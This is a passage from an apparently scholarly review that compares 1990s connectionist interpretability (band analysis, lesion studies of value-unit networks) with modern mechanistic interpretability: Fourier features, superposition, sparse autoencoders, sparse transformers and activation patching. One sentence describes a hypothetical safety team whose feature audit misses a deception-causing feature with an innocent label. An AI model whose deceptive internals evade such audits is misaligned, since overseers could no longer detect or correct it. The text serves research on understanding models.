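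Perez and colleagues also found that different types of unit use the similarity very differently. For example, a value unit with a μ of 0 is most active when its net input is 0, which happens when the two phases are at right angles. They concluded that what the networks do is related to the usual Fourier analysis of music theory but is not the same.

A single hidden unit is not enough to identify a triad. The unit with weights 1, 0, −1 and 0 gives major triads net inputs of 2, 1, −2 or −1, depending on the starting note, and minor triads give the same four values. A second unit with the same pattern shifted by one semitone separates them:

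| Starting note | Major: first unit, second unit | Minor: first unit, second unit |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, −1 | 1, −2 |
| C♯ | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| D | −2, 1 | −1, 2 |
| D♯ | −1, −2 | −2, −1 |

No pair of values appears in both columns. This explains why a network might use the same component in several hidden units with different phases. In the network that Pérez analysed in detail, five of the eight hidden units mainly used component 4 and the other three mainly used component 3.

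### Networks that add on a circle

Mechanistic interpretability researchers later found Fourier components in networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again at 0 after reaching a fixed limit, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 113 numbers instead of twelve. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units, a small version of the kind of network behind today's language models.

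The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon learned these but kept failing on the rest. After about 10,000 sweeps, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. This delayed success on new examples is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network converts each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes an angle of wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network's input weights give the sine and cosine of this angle, and the next layers combine them by the identity

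cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. The output score for each possible answer c then depends on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

With a frequency of 1, a wrong answer next to the correct one would get 99.8% of the maximum score, so the network needs to combine frequencies. It mainly used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

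Several tests supported this account. A formula with only these five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and the error on new sums fell when the researchers replaced those scores with the formula's. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, but removing all the others slightly improved performance.

The music studies did not include comparable tests. The researchers showed that the weights resembled Fourier components, but did not remove a component to see which chords the network would then misclassify. They also trained their networks on every example and never tested them on new ones. Dawson, Frishkopf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Simple Artificial Neural Networks can use Cantometrics to Assign Folk Songs* that they did this because they were interested in the regularities of a particular data set.

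The two groups seem to have worked independently. Nanda and colleagues do not mention the music networks in their review of related work. The introduction to the 2026 folk song article cites the laboratory's music studies and several reviews of explainable AI, but no research on modular addition. Dawson's group found Fourier components through music theory three years before the study of modular addition appeared.

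### Why cyclic problems suit sines and cosines

Moving every input the same distance around a circle changes a Fourier component's phase but not its magnitude. A network that classifies chords must give the same output despite this change, because C major and D major are both major triads. But a network must track the change in phase to perform modular addition, because adding b to a means moving a by b steps.

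The task of measuring the distance between two notes is especially close to modular addition. Two notes m and n that reach a hidden unit through weights of cos(wm) and cos(wn) give a net input of

cos(wm) + cos(wn) = 2 cos(w(m − n)/2) cos(w(m + n)/2).

The first cosine on the right depends on the difference between the notes, which the music task requires, and the second depends on their sum, which modular addition requires.

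*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) points out that modular multiplication on the same 113 numbers also has a hidden circle. The 112 numbers other than 0 are all powers of a single number, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. With a limit of 5, for example, 4 is 2², and 3 is 2³ because removing 5 from 8 leaves 3. Their product is 2⁵, or 32, which is 2 after removing multiples of 5. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis of modular addition to other group operations and notes that ordinary Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition.

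Some components in music give several notes the same weight because twelve is divisible by 2, 3, 4 and 6. These components are the strange circles. The transformer trained on modular addition has none, because 113 is prime and so every frequency from 1 to 112 gives each number a different angle.

Dawson and colleagues suggested that the human mind might use Fourier components to encode music. The modular addition results weaken this suggestion because they show that a network can develop the same kind of structure for a task unrelated to music. The components may reflect the circular arrangement of the inputs more than anything about brains.

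### How training produces the structure

Dawson and colleagues saw no obvious mathematical reason why small corrections to the weights should produce Fourier components. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) says that a precise explanation of why they arise in modular addition was still missing, and offers one for a small network whose hidden units square their net inputs. On this account, training goes through a series of plateaus, and the network acquires a new frequency each time it leaves one.

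In the two-layer networks of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each hidden unit ended up with a single frequency, and the phase of its output weights was twice that of its input weights. The reason is easiest to see if each unit squares its net input. If both numbers reach a unit with phase φ, the square of cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) contains the term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). Output weights with a phase of 2φ match the phase of this term, so the unit supports the correct sum most. Other terms in the square would favour wrong answers, but they can cancel across units with different phases.

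Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, summarises this theory as a competition between frequencies. Each unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and which one wins depends on its initial strength and how well its phases are aligned. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory to a wider class of problems. When the two inputs have separate weights, the output phase matches the sum of the two input phases.

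But Memana also found a case in which a single hidden unit trained on modular addition does not end up with a single frequency. The unit still has Fourier structure, so this only rules out the claim that training always produces one frequency per unit. The case may be relevant to the music networks, where some units matched a single component much better than other units did. None of these results directly explains those networks, though, because classifying a chord is a different task from adding two numbers.

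### Addition in language models

Ordinary addition is not cyclic, but the last digit of a number repeats every ten numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three language models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark described each model's internal representation of a number as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 are in the same place, much as notes in a strange circle share a weight. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the data, but they chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten.

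To test the helix, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. This raised the output score for the right answer by up to 7.21 on average. Inserting the actual activations for the right number raised it by 8.34, and a description using nine principal components, the same number of terms as the helix, raised it by 6.13. A few attention heads (components that move information between words) in GPT-J bring together the helices for the two numbers, and later layers combine them into a helix for the sum, much as the small transformer adds angles.

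The helix was less successful on other tasks. The principal components worked better for multiplication by 1.5, integer division and a simple equation, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in individual neurons instead of a single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined attention heads and neurons in detail only in GPT-J, so their evidence that the other two models have the helix is stronger than their evidence for how those models add with it.

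## Mechanistic interpretability since 2020 and its units of explanation

Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix is a pattern across a whole layer of activations, and no single unit corresponds to it. Research since 2020 has mostly looked for such patterns, whereas Berkeley and colleagues explained their network one hidden unit at a time. The newer research also began with single units, but largely moved away from them because so many had no single meaning.

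### The name and the history behind it

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of online articles by researchers at OpenAI. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, explain that machine learning then focused mostly on image recognition, and interpretability mostly on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's answer. Researchers had begun to doubt those maps, and Olah wanted to distinguish his group's work from them. The group tried to explain an image network's neurons (the field's usual word for units) by the weights that connect them. Several members later moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. In 2021 they compared their aim to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

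Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people use the term "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. The narrow technical sense covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, while the broad technical sense includes any study of a network's activations or weights. Some people use the term for the work of one community, which grew out of AI safety, and others use it for all interpretability research. Band analysis fits the broad technical sense but not the narrow one, because none of its steps changes the network. The later lesion studies come closer to the narrow sense.

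Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often knew little of earlier work. Language researchers had been studying the insides of neural networks since about 2016, and Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the newer community often reinvented these researchers' methods. Popular tutorials in the field often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022.

Two surveys start much earlier. Mueller and colleagues begin in 1986 with backpropagation, then cover Elman's work, the removal of unnecessary units and the extraction of rules. Barez and colleagues go back to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 study of what simple networks can compute. They include Hinton's family network, Elman's sentence network and Giles's finite-state machines in their history, although all three predate the field's name. Neither historical section mentions Bechtel and Abrahamsen, Berkeley or Dawson, and none of the four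 appears in Barez and colleagues' reference list. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history starts in the 2010s, so it omits this whole period.

Both surveys discuss other work from the same years, so age doesn't explain the omission. One reason may be that value units never became a standard part of neural networks. Another may be the break that Mueller and colleagues place around 2012, when researchers began to share a few large trained networks instead of building a small one for each study.

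### Why the field moved from neurons to features

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. A label such as "detects dogs" is then at best incomplete, and switching the neuron off may also affect how the network handles the other concepts. Researchers therefore looked for features, which are usually directions in the space of a layer's activations. A direction assigns a weight to every neuron in the layer, and the weighted sum of their activations measures how strongly the feature is present, just as a unit computes its net input as a weighted sum.

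The design of transformers gives another reason to look for directions. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. No activation function acts on these numbers one at a time, so there is no particular reason to expect a feature to line up with any one of them. In Dawson's networks, by contrast, every hidden unit applies its own bell-shaped activation function, which makes the single unit a natural place to look for features.

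In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units. Two units can represent three features, A, B and C, if their directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in a feature's direction and adding the results gives a reading of that feature.

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
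|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each feature present adds −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, to the readings for the other two. This interference does no harm when only one feature is present, because the network can ignore negative readings. When two are present, each one's reading is half what it should be, and when all three are present, the signals cancel. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. A layer with thousands of units has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles, which keeps the interference small.

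Both units in the table are polysemantic, but band analysis could still interpret unit 2 if only one feature were present at a time. Its activation would be 0.87 for B, 0 for A and −0.87 for C, which gives three clear bands. If the features varied in strength, the bands would blur, because B would give 0.43 at half strength and 0.09 at a tenth, although the direction for B would stay the same.

Superposition resembles the coarse coding that Piercey and Dawson found in their family network, because in both, units jointly represent many things. It is still uncertain whether superposition explains most polysemantic neurons in language models. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Victor Lecomte and colleagues that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

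### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds its features in superposition, a researcher has to recover the directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has many more hidden units than the layer it studies. An encoder turns the layer's activations into feature activations, most of which should be zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the original activations. In the standard version, training reduces

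squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature activations,

where λ sets the price of using features. In the example above, the activations (1, 0) could come from A alone at strength 1. They could also come from A at strength 2 with B and C at strength 1, since the extra parts cancel. Both explanations rebuild the activations perfectly, but the first has a total feature activation of 1 and the second has 4, so the penalty favours the first.

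The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. For a single feature of strength 1 and a λ of 0.2, the loss (1 − a)² + 0.2a is lowest when a, the autoencoder's value for the feature, is 0.9. Some newer versions avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, commonly between 32 and 150.

The autoencoder finds a direction for each feature but does not label what the feature means. To label it, researchers, or language models they use, collect the inputs that activate the feature most and describe what those inputs have in common. According to Barez and colleagues, this approach has recovered millions of features from language models. Many of these features are much closer to having a single meaning than neurons are, and some change the model's behaviour when researchers strengthen or suppress them.

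The recovered features are not always reliable parts of the network. Some never activate, and others are duplicates. A general feature can also stay off when a more specific one activates. For example, a feature for animals might not activate for dogs because dogs have their own feature. Training another autoencoder on the same layer from a different random start can also produce different features. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had found that networks with different starting weights divided up their task differently, but in this case the differences are between descriptions of a single network.

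A more basic criticism is that an autoencoder can rebuild a layer's activations accurately without showing how the network computes them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extends this criticism to related methods that replace parts of a network with simpler functions. The replacement differs in form from the original, so it is hard to trace an explanation back to the network's weights. This makes it hard to know which weights to change to correct a behaviour, or whether the explanation will hold for other kinds of text.

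### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues instead decompose the weights, expressing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point in one direction and outputs that amount along another. If the activations have no component in the first direction, the piece contributes nothing, so most pieces should be unnecessary for any given input.

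Training looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for each input. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces must also leave the answer unchanged. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a net input and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they look unnecessary, but removing only one could change the answer. An earlier version of the method tried random combinations, while the 2026 version searches for the combination that disrupts the output most.

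Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The resulting pieces were about as easy to interpret as the units of earlier methods, and less likely to split one feature into several narrower ones. They also used their understanding of the pieces to edit how the model predicts emoticons. The edit is good evidence that the pieces affect the model's behavior, although the model is tiny by current standards.

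### Features compared with bands

Band analysis and sparse autoencoders both start by recording activations, but they divide them up very differently.

| | Band analysis of the logic network | Sparse autoencoder on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a label | A range of one unit's activation | A direction across a whole layer |
| Meanings | Several per unit, one for each band | Ideally one per direction |
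| Inputs examined | All 576 problems | A sample of text |
| Number of objects | Ten hidden units | Up to millions of features |
| Basis for the label | Properties shared by every input in the band | Usually a summary of the strongest examples |

The highest activations of hidden unit 8 all come from "not both" problems. A researcher who looked only at those examples would have called the unit a "not both" detector and missed the two lower bands that Berkeley and colleagues found, which separate "or" from "if, then". An autoencoder would also have difficulty with this unit. An autoencoder's hidden unit typically turns on when a weighted sum passes a threshold, so from unit 8's activation alone it could pick out everything above or below some point but not the middle band by itself. The autoencoder would need information from the network's other hidden units to give "if, then" its own feature.

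On the other hand, a direction can combine many units from the start, whereas band analysis needs a separate step to find which bands occur together. Piercey and Dawson had to compare four units to describe how the family network represented Victoria's father.

Berkeley and colleagues checked all 576 problems, so a definite feature has no exceptions among them. Nobody can run every possible sentence through a language model, so a feature labeled "legal language" because it responds only to that in the sample may respond to something else in new text.

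Ten units are also few enough for a researcher to report on each one, including the two that could not be interpreted. With millions of features, researchers have to choose which to examine. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that studies 1,000 features selected for their relevance to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model is safer. The team would miss a feature that contributes to deception but has an innocent-looking description.

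### Ranges of activation, again

Some recent researchers have returned to the idea that one neuron can mean different things at different levels of activation. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) uses a clustering algorithm to divide the activations of neurons in image networks into ranges, then labels each range. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas had earlier found unrelated meanings in 31% of neurons, looking only at the highest activations. Over the full range, the 2023 paper found them in about 85% of a sample of 128 neurons. Some ranges had no specific concept, much like the bands near zero that had no definite features. The paper suggests that some of the weaker labels may be a side effect of the clustering algorithm.

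Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, started from labelled texts instead. For each neuron, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of its activations across all the texts on one topic, such as sport or business. The topic's range extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, which covers nearly 99% of the activations if they follow a bell curve. This curve describes how often each activation occurs, whereas the curve in a value unit describes how net input determines activation. In the neurons most active for a topic, different topics tended to have different means. In GPT-2, an early language model, the topics overlapped heavily in the first layers and began to separate around the fifth or sixth.

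To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to make models fail at one topic without affecting the others. They set each chosen neuron to zero, either for every text or only when its activation was in the target topic's range. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for news stories in four categories and encyclopedia articles in fourteen.

| Model and texts | Target topic, whole neuron | Target topic, range only | Other topics, whole neuron | Other topics, range only |
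|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges did almost as much damage to the target topic, and less to the other topics and to Llama's general ability to predict text. The comparison favours ranges by design, however, because the range method changes a neuron only when its activation is within the range. It should therefore do less damage to other topics whenever their activations differ at all from the target's. In a third model, BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other topics.

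The large losses for Llama suggest that its ranges overlap a good deal. If two topics have equally wide bell curves with means two standard deviations apart, about 69% of the second topic's activations fall in the first topic's range. The ranges overlap until the means are five standard deviations apart. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) also describes the categories a neuron responds to as overlapping across levels of activation, although the highest levels are less mixed.

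These ranges resemble bands in that both assign meanings to levels of activation. Berkeley and colleagues found the bands first and then worked out what the inputs in each one shared, whereas Haider and colleagues chose the topics first and then calculated the range for each one. Their method therefore cannot discover a property that nobody had labelled. It also gives every topic a range in every neuron, even if the neuron does not distinguish that topic from the others. Haider and colleagues compare their work with clustering studies from 2023 and 2025 but do not discuss band analysis. They also found that, for features from sparse autoencoders, using a range did less collateral damage than removing the whole feature.

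### Networks designed to be easier to read

Dawson's laboratory changed the units of its networks and found the networks easier to interpret. Some later researchers have changed the design of language models in order to make them easier to interpret. The closest parallel is the softmax linear unit, an activation function that Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) write in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that this function increased the share of neurons that respond to a single concept without making the model worse at predicting text.

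In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited the connections instead. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A model cannot easily spread a concept over many neurons when each has few connections, so training favors keeping concepts separate.

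Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

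One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative activation for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The second neuron encodes the type of mark in its level of activation, much as hidden unit 8 encoded the connective.

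Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a higher average indicates deeper nesting. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average. For example, two opening brackets among 10 symbols give 0.2, but among 40 they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The team tested the model on long nested lists, and it did predict too few closing brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The logic network's rule for modus ponens similarly implies that the network would accept a conclusion with the wrong sign, but Berkeley and colleagues' 576 problems could not test this.

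These explanations took a researcher about a day per circuit, and Gao and colleagues gave them for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Using a larger model with the same number of remaining weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of remaining weights. They do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. Value units did not require comparable extra computation. They learned Medler and Dawson's test problems faster than logistic units did, although those networks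 were far too small to show what would happen in a language model.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen objected that the Gaussian activation function created the bands in the logic network. One could likewise object that the simple circuits exist only because Gao and colleagues removed most of the weights, and that ordinary models work differently. Sparse and ordinary models make the same mistake with long lists, which is some evidence against this. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test of this kind had a weaker effect.

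Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked how many individual weights in such models have a describable purpose. They removed one weight at a time, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose a rule for when the weight matters. A good rule had to account for at least three quarters of the effect of removing the weight. They then tested the rules on ten new samples of text.

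| Model | Weights with a good rule, original text | Weights with a reliably good rule, new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero. The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture, so the difference between them is the clearest evidence that sparse weights help. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no rule that reliably held on new text. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, so a researcher with a good rule may still not know what the weight contributes to the computation.

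## What counts as evidence for an explanation of a network

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim proposed rules for individual weights only after removing each weight and seeing what changed. Berkeley and colleagues only listed the definite features of each band in their 1995 logic network, meaning the properties shared by all the problems in that band, and changed nothing in the network. Such a list cannot show that a hidden unit responds to those properties, or that the output units use its response.

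### Two properties that always occur together

The highest band of hidden unit 3 has two definite features: the second premise repeats the first premise's second letter, and the conclusion repeats its first letter. In all 576 problems, either both features are present or neither is, because each of Bechtel and Abrahamsen's arguments uses one of its two letters in the second premise and the other in the conclusion.

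Two imaginary hidden units illustrate the difficulty. Unit X compares the second letter with the second premise and has no input from the conclusion, while unit Y compares the first letter with the conclusion and has no input from the second premise. Both have a μ of 0 and the cancelling weights from the earlier illustration of matching letters, which give A a value of 2, B a value of 1, C a value of 3 and D a value of 0. Each unit's net input is the difference between the values of the two letters it compares.

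| Argument | Among the 576 problems | X: net input | X: activation | Y: net input | Y: activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then B; B; therefore A | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| If A, then B; A; therefore B | Yes | −1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| If A, then B; B; therefore C | No | 0 | 1.00 | −1 | 0.04 |

For each of the 576 problems, the net inputs to X and Y are either both 0 or equal and opposite. Since the bell curve is symmetrical, X and Y always have the same activation, and band analysis would describe them identically. A new argument like the third one would distinguish them. The weights would also distinguish them, because only Y has weights from the conclusion.

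Clear bands in a hidden unit don't show that later units use the information in them. The unit's weights to every output unit could be zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

### Removing and replacing activations

Researchers can test these claims directly by intervening on the network. In ablation, they hold one unit at a fixed value for every input, let the later units compute their activations as usual, and count the errors. Mozer and Smolensky's relevance measure estimated the effect of doing this. The result can depend on the fixed value. For hidden unit 8, the connective detector in the 1995 network, zero is close to the usual activations for "or" (0.03) and "if, then" (0.11), but not to the usual activation for "not both" (0.82).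 Mean ablation would set the unit to its overall average of 0.32, which is far from all three bands.

Activation patching instead gives a component the activation it had for a different input. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, used it to study how GPT-2 Medium completes syllogisms:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The researchers measure how much higher it scores C, the right answer, than B.
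2. In the corrupted run, an unrelated letter replaces the second B. The premises no longer connect, so B becomes the better continuation.
3. In the intervened run, the model reads the corrupted text again, but the researchers give one component its activation from the clean run.
4. The researchers calculate how far this moves the scores back towards those of the clean run.

If C leads B by 3 in the clean run, trails it by 1 in the corrupted run and leads it by 1 after patching, then patching the component has restored half of the difference between the two runs. The component evidently carries something that depends on the second B, but many different computations could have that effect.

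A more demanding test starts from a proposed algorithm. The researcher states what a component's activation represents, replaces it with the activation from an input where that quantity is different, and uses the algorithm to predict the network's new answer. The predicted answer may be wrong for both original inputs, so the network is unlikely to produce it by accident.

### A test for hidden unit 8

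Unit 8 has an activation of about 0.11 for the valid modus ponens argument "If A, then B; A; therefore B". Berkeley and colleagues could have tested the unit by replacing that activation with 0.82, the value for "not both", leaving the other nine hidden units unchanged, and letting the output units compute the answer.

If the output units got the connective from unit 8 alone, they should now answer as if the connective were "not both". With "not both", an argument is valid when the second premise repeats a letter from the first without changing its sign, so the network should report a valid disjunctive syllogism. The table gives the predictions for all four kinds of "if, then" problem, and for the corresponding swap to the "or" value.

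| "If, then" problem | Predicted answer with the "not both" value | Predicted answer with the "or" value |
|---|---|---|
| Valid modus ponens | Valid disjunctive syllogism | Invalid alternative syllogism |
| Invalid modus ponens | Valid disjunctive syllogism | Invalid alternative syllogism |
| Valid modus tollens | Invalid disjunctive syllogism | Valid alternative syllogism |
| Invalid modus tollens | Invalid disjunctive syllogism | Valid alternative syllogism |

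These predictions assume that the network judges validity from the premises. The assumption is necessary because the swap produces "Not both A and B; A" followed by "B", whereas in training these premises were always followed by "not B".

The network's answers would probably not all match the table. Eight of its ten hidden units were sensitive to the connective, so seven others could still indicate "if, then". The swap raises unit 8's activation by 0.71 and changes each output unit's net input by 0.71 times the connecting weight. An output unit whose net input was exactly μ would drop below 0.5 only if the magnitude of that weight were greater than about 0.66. If no answers changed, a researcher could still identify the connective from unit 8, but the network would not depend on that unit to recognise "not both". If the answers changed to ones outside the table, unit 8 would affect the output,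 but its label would not explain how.

Researchers could then patch more hidden units, using activations from the closest matching problem, "Not both A and B; A; therefore not B". Patching all ten must produce that problem's answer, because the output units receive input only from the hidden units. It would be more informative to find the smallest group of units that produces that answer when patched. As a control, taking unit 8's activation from another "if, then" problem should change nothing.

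The swap to the "or" value would help decide whether unit 8 distinguishes three connectives. The swap changes the activation by only 0.08, so the weight to an output unit would have to be about 5.9 to push that unit from its peak to below 0.5. If the swap never changed an answer, "not both detector" would be the better description of what unit 8 does for the rest of the network.

### The lesion study of 2005

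Medler and colleagues came close to this test with their value unit network for the same logic problems. They held each of its nine hidden units at zero in turn, presented the problems again and forced every output to a definite answer. There are 192 problems for each connective. The last column counts the kinds of error, out of 56 possible combinations of a right answer and a wrong one. (Unit H8 in this network is unrelated to unit 8 in the 1995 network.)

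| Unit removed | "Or" errors | "Not both" errors | "If, then" errors | Kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 96 | 0 | 96 | 7 |
| H2 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 4 |
| H3 | 66 | 59 | 67 | 9 |
| H4 | 67 | 0 | 69 | 6 |
| H5 | 0 | 0 | 192 | 8 |
| H6 | 0 | 192 | 0 | 6 |
| H7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| H8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H9 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 4 |

Without H6, the "not both" detector, the network did worse than chance on "not both" problems. Random guessing among eight answers would get about 24 of the 192 right, but the network got none. Removing H6 therefore did more than take information away. It set the unit's activation to zero, and the output units respond to zero as they would to any other value. If H6 was already near zero for the other connectives, which would explain why they were unaffected, then the lesion gave H6 about the same value on "not both" problems as it has on the others.

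The kinds of error fit this interpretation. The table of predictions for unit 8 contains eight kinds of error for "if, then" problems, four for each of the other connectives. Removing H5 made the network fail every "if, then" problem, and also produced eight kinds of error. By the same reasoning, there are six ways to answer a "not both" problem as if it had another connective, and removing H6 produced six kinds of error. Medler and colleagues did not list the errors, so the match could be a coincidence. A list would show whether the network had substituted one connective for another.

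Their other experiment used a task that imitates the mixture of regular and irregular spelling in English. Networks with 16 hidden units had to copy an eight-digit pattern, but flip each of its last three digits if the first four were 0000 or 1111. Across 20 networks, an average of 4.75 of the 16 units harmed performance on the exceptions more than on the ordinary patterns when removed, and 3.9 did the reverse. In the one network described in detail, three units encoded the exceptions, and removing any of them mainly affected the exceptions. Three others had no interpretable structure, and removing them did little harm. This agreement between the interpretations and the effects of removal is good evidence for the interpretations, and the 1995 analysis had no comparable evidence.

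Medler and colleagues also found that removing units with more variable activations caused more errors. The method itself produces part of this relationship. When a unit is set to zero, the mean squared change in its activation equals the activation's variance plus the square of its mean, so a more variable unit tends to change more.

The opposite effects of removing H5 and H6 form a double dissociation, a pattern that neuropsychologists often take as evidence of separate mechanisms. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, challenges that inference with an example in which the mechanisms for two tasks overlap almost completely. Similar caution applies to the logic network. Without H2 or H3, it failed some of its "if, then" problems and some of its "not both" problems, so the two kinds of problem share much of their processing.

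### Circuits for logical reasoning in language models

Researchers have used interventions to study similar tasks in language models. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, gave models problems with two rules, three facts and a question. In one problem, the rules are that A or B implies C and that D implies E, the facts are the truth values of A, B and D, and the question is about C. The model must write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact. On the version with "or", Google's Gemma-2-9B gave a correct proof and answer about 83% of the time.

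The researchers examined the model just before it wrote the first word of the proof. That word should be A if the question is about C, and D if it is about E. They patched activations from one version of the question into the other to find which attention heads moved the model towards the other answer. They found a circuit of 13 heads in four groups. The first group finds the rule that the question concerns, the second moves this information to the place where the answer begins, the third looks up the relevant facts, and the fourth selects the letter to write.

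To test whether the circuit was sufficient, Hong and colleagues let its attention heads run normally and fixed all the others at their activations from the other question. They then compared the model's preference for the right answer with its usual preference.

| Heads working normally | Share of the usual preference |
|---|---|
| All 13 | 94% |
| All except the rule-locating heads | −97% |
| All except the mover heads | −40% |
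| All except the fact-processing heads | 17% |
| All except the decision heads | −111% |
| None | −100% |

A negative number means that the model gave a higher score to the answer to the other question. The circuit is very complete by this measure, but the 94% is an average difference in scores, not the share of problems solved. The test covers only the processing that depends on which letter the question asks about. It also lets the layers between the attention heads contribute, although patching suggested that most of them contributed little.

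Hong and colleagues also tested what individual heads do. An attention head compares a "query" at its current position with a "key" at each earlier position, and the results determine where it attends. If the rule-locating heads use keys to find the right rule, then giving them keys from a prompt with the two rules in reverse order should make them attend to the wrong one. Reversing the rules in the whole prompt would not test this, because the answer to the problem does not depend on their order. When Hong and colleagues replaced only the keys, the preference for the right answer fell most for the heads they had already identified as rule-locating. This comes much closer to establishing a head's role than showing that removing it harms performance.

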